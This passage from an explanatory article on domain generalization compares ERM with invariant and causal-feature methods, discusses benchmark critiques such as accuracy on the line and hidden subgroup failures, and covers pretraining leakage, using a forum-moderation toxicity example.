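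Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why using all features succeeds. If the domains are positive reweightings of each other, they argue, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. This holds if the weights depend only on the features. If they also depend on the label, a reweighting can reverse a feature's relation to the label. For example, where 90% of the labels are 1, giving the other labels 20 times as much weight reduces that share to 31%. When the weights depend only on the features, the domains have the same support, and the label has the same distribution given *all* the features. Keeping every feature then does not harm ERM, provided it has enough data to approximate the best classifier.

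### Why the causal features did not transfer

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) interpret the same data differently. They examined three of the tasks where using only causal features had done worst relative to using all features. Many features in the causal set had the largest changes in their relation to the label between domains, while for many non-causal features that relation barely changed. The unstable causal features included race and place of birth in the income task, and age in the public health coverage task.

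Machlanski and colleagues argue that causal mechanisms should be stable across domains, so they conclude that the features with unstable relations to the label were either wrongly labelled as causal or affected by unmeasured variables that also affected the label. But a real cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. A cause's relation to the label can also vary because the cause is correlated with another whose effect varies, as in the earlier example. The plots don't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, a user who kept only the "causal" features would have kept unstable ones.

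To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulate

$$y = a\,x + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the others, and $s$ is 1 in training. If $s$ stays at 1 in the test data, the model with all features is better, and if $s$ becomes $-1$, the model with only $x$ is better. If $x$ and $r$ are independent, the switch happens at $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The features in $r$ have to lose more than half of their effect before it pays to drop them.

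However, the simulation doesn't test causality, because $r$ appears in the equation for $y$ and so plays the same role as the slur in $y = x_1 + c\,x_2$. The simulation shows that a predictor should drop features whose effects reverse, whether or not they are causes.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Experiments on images had already raised doubts about IRM in 2020. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for selecting models. In its experiments, carefully tuned ERM matched the best results on all the datasets. The paper also argued that a method for new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. IRM's success on the noisy Colored MNIST, for example, depended on tuning with data from the test environment.

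Three years later, Gupta and colleagues still described the field's "bitter lesson" as the absence of any proposal that convincingly beats ERM.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, dispute what follows from this lesson. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. They argue that this happens because the new domains contain no change that makes spurious features harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited show the pattern.

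In the earlier example with two binary features, the model that relied on the spurious feature was more accurate than the invariant model both in training and under the mild shift. The invariant model was more accurate only under the strong shift. A benchmark with the mild shift would therefore rank ERM first, even though ERM relies entirely on the spurious feature.

Accuracy on the line thus suggests that a benchmark can't test robustness to spurious features, but a benchmark without it may not be able to either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) find in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. A dataset might therefore look like a good test of invariance partly because its labels are careless.

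This argument fits Nastl and Hardt's observation that features outside the causal set helped in new domains. Machlanski and colleagues found that many of those features changed little. Nastl and Hardt's simulations also show that causal features are the best choice only when the shift is strong.

In two of the five tasks with anti-causal features, models trained on these features alone did extremely badly in the new domain. This suggests that the shift affected the features, although a change in how common each label is could have contributed. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Evidently, an unstable feature that predicts badly alone can still help when combined with others. A benchmark therefore needs a shift large enough to harm the full model, in addition to an unstable feature.

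Even if the argument is right, the 16 tasks provide evidence about how often harmful shifts occur. If they were a random sample, the lack of any win for causal features would imply with 95% confidence that such wins occur in fewer than 17% of cases. That bound is slightly too high to settle the matter, because in the model above ERM's use of $x_3$ stopped helping at about 15%. The uncertainty is also larger than the bound suggests, because the tasks were not a random sample and four of them came from the same American census survey.

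A benchmark that contains only harmful shifts has the opposite bias. Users can learn from it which method still predicts well when a correlation reverses, but not how likely a reversal is. For example, Wang and colleagues test their 2026 method on simulated data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in training, but 20% and 0.1% of the time in the test. Success on this test supports the method for users who expect a reversal, but is little evidence of how well it would work in the average deployment.

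Collecting different data may also help more than changing the algorithm. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this for Colored MNIST. Standard methods did very badly when colour's link to the label was reversed only in the test domain. Adding a training domain with a weaker link in the *original* direction left a large accuracy gap between the reversed domain and the others. Adding one with a reversed link made the accuracies much closer. For a moderator worried about angry replies, data from one forum where they don't follow toxic comments may therefore be more useful than data from several more forums where they do.

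### Failures that an average conceals

A method can do well on average in a new environment and still fail on the comments that matter most. Suppose 5% of comments contain the slur. One model is 90% accurate on ordinary comments and 20% accurate on those with the slur, while another is 88% and 60% accurate. Their overall accuracies are 86.5% and 86.6%, so a benchmark that reports only the average would show almost no difference between them.

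Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such cases systematically. Their method, OODSelect, searches a test set for groups of examples on which accuracy in the training domains no longer predicts accuracy in the new domain. They find coherent groups of this kind across widely used benchmarks, so ERM's high average scores are weaker evidence that spurious features do little harm. But OODSelect is designed to find failures, so finding such a group doesn't show that IRM would do better on it.

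These failures can be serious in medicine. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model could have high accuracy on archived X-rays and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet. We know in advance that these patients won't have the tubes when the model is used as intended, so the case for dropping the feature doesn't depend on how common such shifts are in benchmarks.

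The article also reports that the audit covered Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well. A moderator therefore shouldn't assume that results from census tables apply to forum comments. Separately testing the comments that contain contested words takes little effort and would reveal the difference between the two models above.

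### Large pretrained models

Pretraining complicates all of these comparisons because it makes it less clear which environments are new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights, which may leak information about that domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about foundation models, whose web-scale training data cover so many domains that they may include the test domain.

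A language model's pretraining data may well include public comments from both forums. High accuracy on a "new" public forum could then reflect familiarity with that forum rather than an ability to generalise. Private forums, or comments posted after the pretraining data ended, would be a better test. This criticism applies to both ERM and IRM if they start from the same pretrained model, so it doesn't explain why one beats the other. But a small difference between them on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of how they would compare on a community the model has never encountered.

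A prompt to a pretrained language model can also include *labelled* examples, which makes it easy to adapt the model in a way that goes beyond ICRM. Ten labelled comments that contain the slur would supply the information about $c$ that unlabelled text may lack. The moderator should check the result on further labelled comments from that forum, since models in the research on queer slang tended to misread the author as an outsider.
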